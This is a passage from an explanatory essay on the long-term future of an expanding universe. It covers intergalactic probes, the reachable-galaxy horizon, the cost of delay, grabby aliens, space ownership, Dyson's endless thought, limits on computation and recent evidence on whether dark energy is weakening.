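Dust is a more serious problem. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. If *d* is the distance, *A* the probe's cross-section and *ρ* the density of dangerous grains, the number of probes needed for one to arrive is

$$R=e^{dA\rho}$$

For the farthest galaxies, this gives about 31 probes per galaxy, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 40. With ten times as much dust, each would need hundreds of trillions. Galaxies a tenth as far away would still need only 31 each, but there are only a thousandth as many.

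The calculation also assumes that each probe can shrink its cross-section to one square centimetre while it coasts. A 15-tonne probe with the density of water would then be a rod 150 kilometres long. A shorter, wider probe would hit far more dust and would need a shield, perhaps one that flew ahead of it. Armstrong and Sandberg mention such shields but leave them out of the design.

The launchers get little attention in the plan. A gun that accelerated a probe to 80% of light speed at 100,000 times Earth's gravity would have to be about 60 million kilometres long, slightly more than the distance from Mercury to the Sun. Pushing the probes with lasers would avoid the long barrel, but nobody has used lasers to move anything that heavy.

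Armstrong and Sandberg allowed a few thousand years for AI and self-copying machines to arrive, and the 31 years in their plan start only once the machines exist. Advanced AI looks much closer in 2026, but no machine can yet copy itself from raw rock. Epoch AI calls the plan a striking example of detailed engineering for a future technology, but it includes no estimate of how much AI would speed up development.

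### The edge of the reachable universe

No probe could reach most of the galaxies that telescopes show, however good it was, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Ord (2021) explains the limit in *The Edges of Our Universe*. Let *a*(*t*) be how many times farther apart distant galaxies are at time *t* than they are now. Light that leaves today can reach galaxies that are now at most this far away:

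$$R=\int_{\text{now}}^{\infty}\frac{c\,dt}{a(t)}$$

In the long run, distances between groups of galaxies will double every 12 billion years. Measured in today's distances, light will then travel only half as far in a year as it did 12 billion years earlier. If space already expanded this way, the farthest that light leaving now could ever get would be 12/ln 2, or 17.3 billion light-years, in today's distances. With the expansion history that astronomers have measured, the limit is 16.5 billion light-years.

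That region holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe. Armstrong and Sandberg's totals are lower partly because they count only bright galaxies, and partly because a coasting probe gradually loses speed relative to the galaxies around it. A probe launched at half the speed of light can travel about 4 billion light-years. If it stopped along the way to regain its speed, it could travel twice as far and reach eight times as many galaxies.

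Each year the boundary moves in by about one light-year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, which is 16.5 billion light-years, so the fraction lost each year is 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or about one part in 5 billion. That is roughly three galaxies. Waiting a million years would lose 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and a billion years about 20%. After 150 billion years a civilisation could no longer leave the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies that gravity holds together with ours.

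All these figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density, an assumption astronomers are still testing. If dark energy weakened enough for the acceleration to stop, there might be no such boundary.

### What a delay costs

Losing three galaxies a year to delay seems like a reason to hurry. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) measured the loss in lives. He supposed that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies around ours, has 10¹³ stars, and that computers powered by each star could run 10²⁵ human minds. Every second of delay would then lose about 10²⁹ possible lives. With only ten billion biological people around each star, the loss would still be more than 10¹³ possible lives per second.

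But Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny share of the future, while extinction loses all of it. He estimated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. At Ord's rate of loss, the same reduction would be worth a delay of about 50 million years.

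Staying on one planet is still risky. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that the yearly risk of a natural disaster ending civilisation is about 5,000 times the share of galaxies lost each year. That is a reason to settle a few nearby places fairly early, but not to race for distant galaxies.

The argument also depends on counting it as a loss when possible people never exist. Someone who cares only about people who exist now, or who will exist anyway, would not see an empty galaxy as a loss. Bostrom points out that such a person might even prefer faster progress, because it could let people alive today live long enough to enjoy the results. That person would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk that moving too fast would kill everyone.

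### Colonies that can never write home

Long before every probe arrives, the civilisation breaks into parts that cannot talk to one another. Olson (2022) works out when, in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*. He treats the 16.6 billion light-years that he takes as light's remaining range as a budget, $R_{\max}$. Settling a galaxy at distance *R* at a fraction *v* of light speed uses up *R*/*v* of it, and each message sent afterwards uses up another *R*. The farthest colony that can still exchange *n* messages with home is therefore at

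$$R_n=\frac{v\,R_{\max}}{1+vn}$$

If a civilisation expands at a steady speed *v*, measured as a fraction of light speed, colonies can send a message home from only 1/(1 + *v*)³ of the volume it finally occupies. At 26% of light speed, colonies in half of that volume can never send one. The share that is out of contact rises to 83% at 80% of light speed, and to seven-eighths near the speed of light. Nearer colonies can communicate for much longer. A colony in NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, could exchange about 2,770 messages with the Milky Way before contact ended permanently.

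For several billion years, people at home could keep sending advice to colonists in a galaxy 10 billion light-years away, and it would arrive. But if the colonists had travelled at 80% of light speed, nobody at home could ever learn whether they had followed it.

The colonists would therefore have to bring their values with them, stored in the probe like the constitution in MacAskill's scenario. Ord warns that values might drift so far over billions of years that a new civilisation would in effect have replaced the original one. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would help because it involves few generations, and each round of copying and settling is another chance for values to change. Robin Hanson had argued that when civilisations spread by short hops, selection would come to favour whoever expanded fastest and left least behind. Having only two or three launches between home and the last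 star would leave much less opportunity for such selection. It would also make the first launch more dangerous, since a mistake in the founders' values could reach hundreds of millions of galaxies.

### If somebody else has already started

If the plan is feasible, aliens could have carried it out too. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. Nobody has found such a probe, so civilisations that want to expand are extremely rare, or some step is much harder than it looks, or the probes are here and hidden.

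Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, think that some are on their way. Their argument starts from how early people seem to have appeared:

1. Evolution had to get through several very unlikely steps to produce a civilisation. With *n* such steps, the chance of finishing within a given time grows as that time to the power *n*. If *n* is 6, a planet that lasts twice as long is 64 times as likely to succeed.
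2. Many small stars will shine for far longer than the Sun. So most civilisations ought to appear long after today, and people are surprisingly early.
3. "Grabby" aliens, who expand fast and visibly change what they occupy, would explain this. Once they have filled the universe, no new civilisation can appear in empty space, so every civilisation that sees an empty sky has to be early.
4. They must expand very fast. If they were slow, people would probably see large regions that they had changed. The light from a fast civilisation arrives only shortly before its ships do, so few observers ever see one coming.

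On this model, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and people or their successors could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, far fewer than the billions in Armstrong and Sandberg's table. The project's website, *Grabby Aliens*, gives their frequency as about one per million galaxies.

Step 2 is the most doubtful. If the planets of small stars are unsuitable for life, perhaps because of flares, people are not especially early and no aliens are needed to explain their timing. Hanson and his co-authors reply that this objection assumes advanced life can arise only in conditions much like Earth's. Even so, the model draws its conclusions from a single known civilisation. Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord have argued that uncertainty about biology makes it plausible that people are alone in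 the observable universe.

We would lose more by delaying if we had rivals. Suppose others surrounded us, expanded as fast as we could, and would meet us in a billion years if we left now. Waiting a million years would then reduce our eventual volume by about 0.15%, compared with 0.02% in an empty universe. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of nearly seven million years.

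By the time we see a rival civilisation start to expand, it may already be close to us. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2017) assumes that both sides expand at the same speed and that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. If a civilisation 3 billion light-years away expands at 90% of light speed, its front will have covered nine-tenths of the distance to us by the time we see it start. By Olson's formula, we could still settle about 35% of the volume otherwise open to us if both sides expand at half the speed of light, but only 6% at 90%. Above about 75% of light speed, increasing both sides' speed also reduces the absolute volume we could settle. Two such civilisations on opposite sides of the sky could block our expansion in every direction.

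### Who may claim Mercury?

Before anyone meets aliens, countries and companies on Earth would have to agree on who owns the solar system. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim the Moon or a planet. It does not clearly establish who owns material that a company digs up, and a 2015 American law lets US citizens keep what they mine in space. A company might therefore be able to mine all of Mercury without ever claiming the planet.

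Getting to space has become much cheaper. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* puts the cost of launching a kilogram at roughly $50,000 on the Space Shuttle and less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. Ivliev (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that SpaceX plans up to a million satellites for AI computing. In the longer run, the company wants to build satellite parts on the Moon and add 500 to 1,000 terawatts of computing power a year. The upper figure is about 50 times the world's present energy use. Ivliev rightly treats these plans as ambitions, but they show that companies already hope to use resources that nobody owns.

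*How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* gives two reasons for settling the rules for space before AGI arrives. First, one country or company could use the solar system's resources to become more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Second, almost all the resources anyone can ever use lie beyond the solar system, so choices about who owns them are "decisions about almost everything that will ever happen". The essay suggests pressing for an international understanding of the Outer Space Treaty that would help prevent lock-in. The subject has since become more pressing, and in November 2026 Forethought released a podcast episode on American dominance in space launches.

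The Mercury plan shows why it would be risky to wait and see. Most of the planet is dismantled in the last four years, so a project that looked small for a quarter of a century could give its owner nearly all the Sun's power before other governments had agreed on a response.

Banning probes to other stars for a century while people negotiated would lose only about one part in 50 million of the reachable galaxies. The ban would be hard to enforce, because a group with just a millionth of the finished swarm's power could launch a pair of fusion probes about every half a minute. Rules would therefore have to be in place before the swarm was built, and somebody would have to watch every large launcher.

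### Reasons to stay at home

A superintelligence might not want to settle other galaxies. Ivliev discusses a 2026 article by the astronomer Sergey Popov, who argues that people have mostly wanted to spread through the galaxy for prestige or romance, and that a rational AI might drop the idea. The futurist John Smart suggests that advanced civilisations turn inwards, towards ever denser and more efficient computing. Distance is a drawback for a mind that wants quick answers, because a signal takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

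Colonies could also become rivals. They would have the same technology as the home civilisation, and if their values drifted, nobody could correct them in time. A cautious superintelligence might therefore decide that leaving other galaxies empty is safer than settling them.

Safety can also be a reason to leave. Ivliev expects civilisations to send out at least a few quiet probes as insurance against disaster. Launching one 10-kilogram probe a year, at 1% of light speed, would be enough to send one to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years in 10,000 years. Bostrom has argued that even a machine that cared only about its home planet would want distant resources, to build defences or work out better plans. But Olson points out that a colony beyond signalling range could not help with either. Such a machine would gain nothing from up to seven-eighths of the volume it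 could settle, and would presumably stop expanding at the limit of signalling range.

Armstrong and Sandberg's more general reply is that a civilisation would stay at home only if everyone in it agreed to. A religious sect, a band of exiles or a few enthusiasts could launch probes if energy were cheap enough. A government that wanted to stop them might send its own probes first to police other galaxies, even if it had no other use for those galaxies. This argument is convincing for a civilisation with many independent groups, but a single superintelligence that controlled every launcher could decide alone to keep everyone at home.

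## Dyson's endless thought and the last usable energy

However many galaxies a civilisation settles, it can collect only a finite amount of energy, and the last stars will cool within about 100 trillion years. The physicist Freeman Dyson calculated in *Time without end* (1979) that minds could outlast the stars and think without limit on a finite store of energy if they slowed down and hibernated as the universe cooled.

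His timetable for the far future, with some later figures added, looks like this:

| Years from now | Event |
|---|---|
| About 100 billion | Expansion has carried every galaxy outside the Local Group out of reach |
| 1.4 trillion | Space is about as cold as it will ever be |
| 10¹⁴ | The last small stars have cooled |
| 10¹⁹ | Most stars have drifted out of their galaxies, and the rest have fallen into central black holes |
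| At least 10³⁴ | Protons decay, if they decay at all |
| 10⁶⁴ | A black hole with the mass of the Sun evaporates |
| Up to 10¹⁰⁰ | The largest black holes evaporate |

Black holes would be the last large source of energy, because they slowly give off radiation. One with a trillion times the Sun's mass would emit only about 10⁻⁴⁸ watts on average over its life. Whether any mind could run on that much power depends on the minimum energy a thought requires.

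### How to think forever on a finite store

Dyson assumes that consciousness depends on a mind's structure rather than its material, so life could move from flesh into a computer or a cloud of charged dust. He adds a scaling law, under which a copy of a mind with every energy halved, kept in surroundings at half the absolute temperature, would have the same experiences at half the speed.

1. A mind at temperature *T* has *fT* moments of consciousness per second. A person at 300 kelvin has about one, so *f* is 1/300.
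2. Each moment creates a fixed amount of disorder, or entropy, written *Q*. Getting rid of it at temperature *T* takes an energy of *kTQ*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant.
3. The mind therefore uses power at the rate *fT* × *kTQ*, or *kfQT*². At half the temperature it thinks half as fast on a quarter of the power, so each thought costs half as much.
4. Let the temperature fall with time as $t^{-p}$. The total amount of thought grows as $\int t^{-p}\,dt$, which has no limit if *p* is at most 1. The total energy grows as $\int t^{-2p}\,dt$, which stays finite if *p* is more than ½.

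A *p* between ½ and 1 is not enough, because the mind also has to shed its waste heat. It produces heat at a rate proportional to *T*², but a radiator with a fixed number of electrons can emit heat at a rate proportional to *T*³ at most, which falls faster as the temperature drops. A society as complex as humanity, with as many electrons as Earth's living things contain, would produce heat faster than it could radiate it below about 10⁻²¹ kelvin. It could therefore get no colder, and would eventually run out of energy.

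Dyson's solution is hibernation. The minds sleep most of the time while their radiator goes on shedding heat. If the fraction of time they spend awake falls in proportion to *T*, both integrals gain another factor of $t^{-p}$. Dyson chose *p* = 3/8, which gives

$$\text{thought}\;\propto\int_{t_0}^{\infty} t^{-3/4}\,dt=\infty,\qquad \text{energy}\;\propto\int_{t_0}^{\infty} t^{-9/8}\,dt=8\,t_0^{-1/8}.$$

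By the time the universe is 10,000 times its present age, these minds are 32 times colder than at the start, awake 3% of the time, and have a thousandth as many thoughts per year. Their total thought still grows tenfold each time the age of the universe grows 10,000-fold. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as humanity could continue like this forever on the energy the Sun emits in about eight hours.

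The integrals are correct, but the scaling law is a guess that the equations of quantum mechanics make plausible. Dyson admitted he had no idea what could serve as a nerve, an eye or a memory at such temperatures.

### The lowest temperature

Dyson's argument needs surroundings that cool towards absolute zero. In 1998 astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating. If dark energy keeps a constant density, the surroundings cannot cool below a fixed temperature, as Krauss and Starkman explain in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (1999). Constant dark energy surrounds every observer with a horizon, and nothing beyond it can ever reach them. Quantum theory predicts that this horizon fills space with extremely faint radiation at about 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Nobody has detected this radiation, which is too faint for any present instrument.

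A mind can't stay colder than its surroundings without running a refrigerator, which uses more energy than the cold saves. Nor can it live on the radiation, since cooling a body again takes more energy than the radiation supplies. Each moment of thought therefore costs at least $kT_{\min}Q$, and a store of energy *E* pays for at most

$$\frac{E}{kT_{\min}Q}$$

moments. Dyson's eight hours of sunlight would buy a society like ours about 3 × 10⁵⁰ of them, or some 10⁴³ years of experience at the present speed. That is finite, but it is hardly a short life.

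The universe's accelerating expansion also removes evidence. According to Krauss and Starkman, light from beyond our local supercluster of galaxies will be stretched about 5,000-fold in the next 150 billion years, and by the same factor again in each 150 billion years after that. In a little over two trillion years, its waves will be longer than the distance to the horizon. Astronomers who began work then could not discover that other galaxies had ever existed. They could read about them in old records but would have no way to check. Unlike the logical limits on knowledge, which apply equally at all times, this limit leaves later learners worse off than we are.

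Krauss and Starkman go further, arguing that thought must end in any expanding universe, even one that cools forever. They give several reasons. A hibernating mind needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will one day break with nobody awake to repair it. The radiation of space becomes so thin that a mind receives its last particle of light and can no longer exchange heat with its surroundings. And a machine made of finite matter has a finite number of states, so it must eventually repeat itself or use energy to erase old memories.

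These arguments are less secure than the one about temperature, because they depend on what nobody will ever manage to build. A computer with a fixed number of atoms can store only a limited number of bits, but Dyson had already suggested storing information in a continuous quantity, such as the angle between two stars, which can be measured to more decimal places as the stars move apart. The number of places grows only with the logarithm of time, so doubling the memory requires waiting until the universe's age, in years, is the square of what it was. This method fails in an accelerating universe, because the receding stars disappear.

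### What it costs to erase a bit

Computer science gives a more exact price for the smallest step in thinking. A computer erases a bit when it resets a memory cell to 0, whatever the cell held before. Two possible states become one, so the cell loses an entropy of *k* ln 2, and the surroundings must gain at least as much. If they are at temperature *T*, that takes an energy of

$$E=kT\ln 2$$

This minimum is the Landauer limit. At 3 kelvin, close to the present temperature of space, it is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 3 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules.

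| Surroundings | Temperature | Cost of erasing one bit | Bits erased per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warm room | 300 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Space today | 3 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²³ J | 3.5 × 10²² |
| Space in about 270 billion years | 10⁻⁸ K | 9.6 × 10⁻³² J | 10³¹ |
| The far-future horizon | 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ J | 3.9 × 10⁵² |

A computer can avoid most of this energy use by not erasing anything. It keeps every intermediate result, copies out the answer and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns its memory to the starting state. In principle, such reversible computing uses almost no energy. But copying out each answer uses up blank memory, and stray heat and quantum effects sometimes flip a bit, which the computer has to correct by erasing the error. Over a long enough time, storing answers and correcting errors will use up any finite supply of usable energy.

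Physics also limits how fast a system can change. A system with energy *E* needs at least πħ/(2*E*) seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. One joule therefore allows at most 6 × 10³³ changes per second. This limit will rarely matter, because the mass of a single electron contains enough energy for a change every 2 × 10⁻²¹ seconds. Distance matters more, because a message takes 326 million years to cross a supercluster.

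Vaas's article *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) recounts a later calculation by Krauss and Starkman that Moore's law could continue for 600 years at most, because the universe's accelerating expansion leaves each civilisation with a finite region of space. If computing power doubled every two years, it would grow by a factor of about 10⁹⁰ in that time.

### Sleeping until computing is cheaper

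If a joule will erase 10³⁰ times as many bits in the far future as it does now, as in the last row of the table, a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should save its energy and wait. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) proposes that old alien civilisations are doing this, which would explain why nobody has seen them. The paper calls this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot season. By its figures, the mass of the Earth, turned into energy late enough, could power more computing than the whole observable universe could today.

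The wait might not feel long, since software can pause and restart. But the sleepers would need machines to guard their territory and stop any group from waking early to use the saved energy.

The factor of 10³⁰ is an upper limit. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, quantum effects flip more bits than heat does, so further cooling no longer makes memory more reliable. At the horizon temperature, even a radiator as large as a supercluster would need 10¹⁷ years to shed the heat from one erasure. Sandberg and his co-authors consider a civilisation at 10⁻⁸ kelvin more realistic. It could run a supercluster on 10 billion watts, about the output of a few large power stations. In all, it could erase 10⁹³ bits, about 300 million times as many as at 3 kelvin.

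Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that waiting brings no such gain in a universe like the present one. They argue that a computer uses up order rather than energy, and that one bit of order erases one bit of error at any temperature. The Landauer limit depends on the temperature of space only if the computer dumps its entropy into space, and it can put the entropy elsewhere.

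Suppose a civilisation has two identical blocks, one at 400 kelvin and one at 100 kelvin, which each take one joule to warm by one degree. An engine can run on the difference between them and use the work to erase bits, passing the entropy to the cooler block, until both are at 250 kelvin. The entropy of the blocks has then risen by

$$\ln\frac{250^2}{400\times100}\approx0.45\ \text{joules per kelvin,}$$

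which is enough to erase 4.7 × 10²² bits. The temperature of space appears nowhere in the calculation, so the civilisation gains nothing by doing this a trillion years later.

Waiting helps only after everything within reach has come to the same temperature. The only temperature difference left is then between that warmer matter and the sky, and it grows as the sky cools. Even then, a civilisation could enclose some of today's cold radiation in a box and use it as another cold block. So a civilisation should start waiting only once it controls all the matter it can get and has used up the order in it.

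The objection seems right, and Sandberg had confirmed to the three critics that they had summarised his argument fairly. A civilisation doesn't have to choose between computing now and computing later, because it can use today's order at once, keep the leftover heat from escaping, and sleep afterwards. By this reasoning, sleeping aliens who let their stars shine into empty space waste something they can never get back. Sandberg and his co-authors consider the loss small, because a typical star radiates away only about 0.07% of its mass.

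There is still a reason to compute slowly, since running a process faster creates more friction. Bennett and his co-authors also admit that their model is crude, because it treats the radiation of space as a bath of unlimited size. The model might be wrong about the last stages, when the radiation has become extremely thin.

### Gathering the stars

All these strategies use the universe as it is. In *Life Versus Dark Energy* (2018), the astrophysicist Dan Hooper asks how a civilisation could keep more stars within reach. He imagines probes that spread outwards, surround each star with solar collectors, and use the star's own light to propel it to the Local Group before expansion carries it away. Once a star arrived, gravity would hold it there.

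If all of a star's light went into moving it, its speed after a time *t* would be

$$v=\sqrt{\frac{2Lt}{M}}$$

where *L* is its power and *M* its mass. The Sun would reach 1.2% of the speed of light in a billion years. A mirror that simply reflected sunlight in one direction would achieve about 170 times less, because light carries little momentum for its energy. The engine would have to throw out part of the star's mass instead, and Hooper leaves it to the civilisation to work out how.

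The best stars to collect have between 0.2 and 1 times the Sun's mass, because much heavier stars burn out on the way and very light ones are too dim to outrun the expansion of the universe. If travel is limited to a tenth of the speed of light, a civilisation that started now could collect stars from as far as 210 million light-years away. In 30 billion years it would have several thousand times as much starlight as if it had stayed at home.

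Sandberg and his co-authors reach a similar figure for matter of all kinds. Under optimistic assumptions, a civilisation could increase the mass of its supercluster about 2,700-fold, but only 7.7% of the mass it could reach would arrive, because it would use the rest as fuel. If gas and dark matter could not be used as fuel, the increase would be only a few dozen-fold.

The speeds and distances are calculated from known physics, but the engines are speculative. Even complete success would change only how much energy ends up in one place, which would allow a few thousand times as much thought but not an endless amount.

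### Could intelligence change the universe's fate?

Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist, thought that a civilisation could live forever in its own experience. His Omega Point theory requires a universe that stops expanding and collapses. As Vaas describes it in *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future*, the civilisation first fills the whole universe and then steers the collapse so that space shrinks faster in some directions than in others. This creates temperature differences that can drive engines, and the differences grow without limit near the end. They supply enough energy for the civilisation to think faster and faster, so that it has infinitely many thoughts even though the collapse takes a finite time.

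Dyson had reached the opposite conclusion for a universe that collapses equally in all directions. If τ is the time left, the temperature of space rises as $\tau^{-2/3}$. By his scaling law, the amount of thought is then $\int\tau^{-2/3}\,d\tau$, which is finite, and the energy it requires is $\int\tau^{-4/3}\,d\tau$, which is infinite. Tipler's steering is meant to avoid this, but it depends on physics at densities where no theory has been tested.

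Accelerating expansion undercuts the plan, because a universe that expands ever faster does not collapse, and its horizons would prevent any civilisation from filling it or acting everywhere at once. Dyson had wondered about the reverse project, breaking open a collapsing universe so that part of it expanded forever, but said he did not know whether this was possible.

A civilisation might also try to alter dark energy. Sandberg and his co-authors think this is unlikely to work. Any change would begin in one place and spread no faster than light, so it could never reach the whole universe. And because dark energy makes up 68% of the universe's mass and energy, even a slight change in it could release enough energy to destroy the region the civilisation was trying to preserve.

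The possible damage has been compared to vacuum decay, which would destroy everything it reached. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state. If a small bubble of a lower energy state formed, it would grow at almost the speed of light, and the particles that make up atoms might no longer exist in their present form inside it. Measurements of the heaviest known particles suggest that our vacuum may be unstable in this way, but that it would on average last vastly longer than the universe has existed. Nobody knows a way to trigger the decay. Cosmic rays have collided at far higher energies than any human machine can reach, apparently without harm.

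Starting such a bubble is the only way anyone has described to change the fate of an accelerating universe, and whether a superintelligence could do it is pure speculation. The bubble would destroy the part of the universe it reached, and nobody would see it coming, because its light would arrive only just before it did. If dark energy is constant, a bubble that started here could never get further than a light signal sent from here, which is also the limit for probes.

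### Is dark energy weakening?

Nearly all these conclusions depend on whether dark energy stays constant. The best evidence comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a telescope instrument in Arizona that is mapping tens of millions of galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be one particular distance apart. Astronomers can work out how fast the universe expanded at different times by measuring how large that distance looks at different depths in space. Berkeley Lab's *New DESI Results Strengthen Hints That Dark Energy May Evolve* (March 2025) reported signs that dark energy has changed over the past 11 billion years.

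Cosmologists describe dark energy by *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density. A constant dark energy has a *w* of exactly −1. To test for change, they fit the formula

$$w=w_0+w_a(1-a)$$

where *a* is the size of the universe compared with today. The strength of the evidence depends on which data go in. At 3σ, data that strange would turn up by chance about once in 370 times if dark energy were constant. Physicists usually wait for 5σ, or about one in two million.

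- DESI's measurements alone fit a constant. An analysis from February, *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026), found a difference of only 1.4σ. In June Forero-Sánchez, Novell-Masot and colleagues (2026), in *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO*, added a measure of how galaxies cluster in threes, and the difference fell below 1σ.
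- With the radiation left over from the early universe included, they found 2.8σ, and with exploding stars (supernovae) as well, 3.1σ.
- The Dark Energy Survey, a separate project, combined its own data with DESI's and others'. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026) report 3.0σ in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, with $w_0$ at −0.82 and $w_a$ at −0.63. Leaving out one kind of data at a time gave between 2.3σ and 3.2σ.
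- In September a catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae gave further support for change, as reported by Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*.

Experts disagree about how to interpret this. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" that the universe is expanding differently than expected. The cosmologist George Efstathiou is even more certain that the DESI team has misinterpreted its data. He disputes the team's estimate that the chance of a fluke is one in 50,000, or a little over 4σ. In the 2026 analyses, which use recalibrated supernovae, that chance is higher, at one in a few hundred. Hints at this level have often disappeared, so a constant dark energy remains a reasonable bet, though a less safe one than in 2024.

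A more radical claim has not held up. In 2025 a team at Yonsei University in Seoul reanalysed supernova data and suggested that the universe's expansion is not accelerating. *The universe is still accelerating* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) calls the claim a false alarm, and *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) reports that astronomers were relieved.

If the fitted formula continued to hold, dark energy would lose about 60% of its density by the time distances had doubled, and the expansion would stop accelerating in roughly nine billion years. But the formula is a convenient description of the past, and no theory predicts that it will hold in the future.

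| Future of dark energy | Temperature of space | Total amount of thought | What a civilisation should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | Never below 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K | Finite | Gather stars within 100 billion years |
| Fades towards nothing | Falls towards zero | Endless by Dyson's algebra, finite by Krauss and Starkman's other arguments | Hurry less, since more galaxies may stay within reach |
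| Turns into an attraction | Rises without limit as space collapses | Finite according to Dyson, endless according to Tipler | Prepare for the collapse |
| Grows stronger | Depends on how fast it grows | Finite | Use all its energy before expansion tears matter apart |

Krauss and Starkman show that if dark energy fades slowly enough, with its density falling less than fourfold each time distances double, the expansion keeps accelerating and every civilisation is still confined to a finite region. Fading alone would not make the universe collapse, and Schilling calls a collapse a remote possibility. A collapse would restore the first premise of Tipler's theory but none of the others.

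In *Forecast for the Next Eon*, Ćirković argues that cosmology could become a practical subject long before the universe runs down, because a civilisation that wants to achieve as much as it can needs to know which future it faces. DESI plans to release the data behind its 2025 result in spring 2027. More data could show that dark energy is changing, but no measurement can show that it is exactly constant, and a drift too slow to notice in 11 billion years could still decide what happens over 10¹⁰⁰ years.
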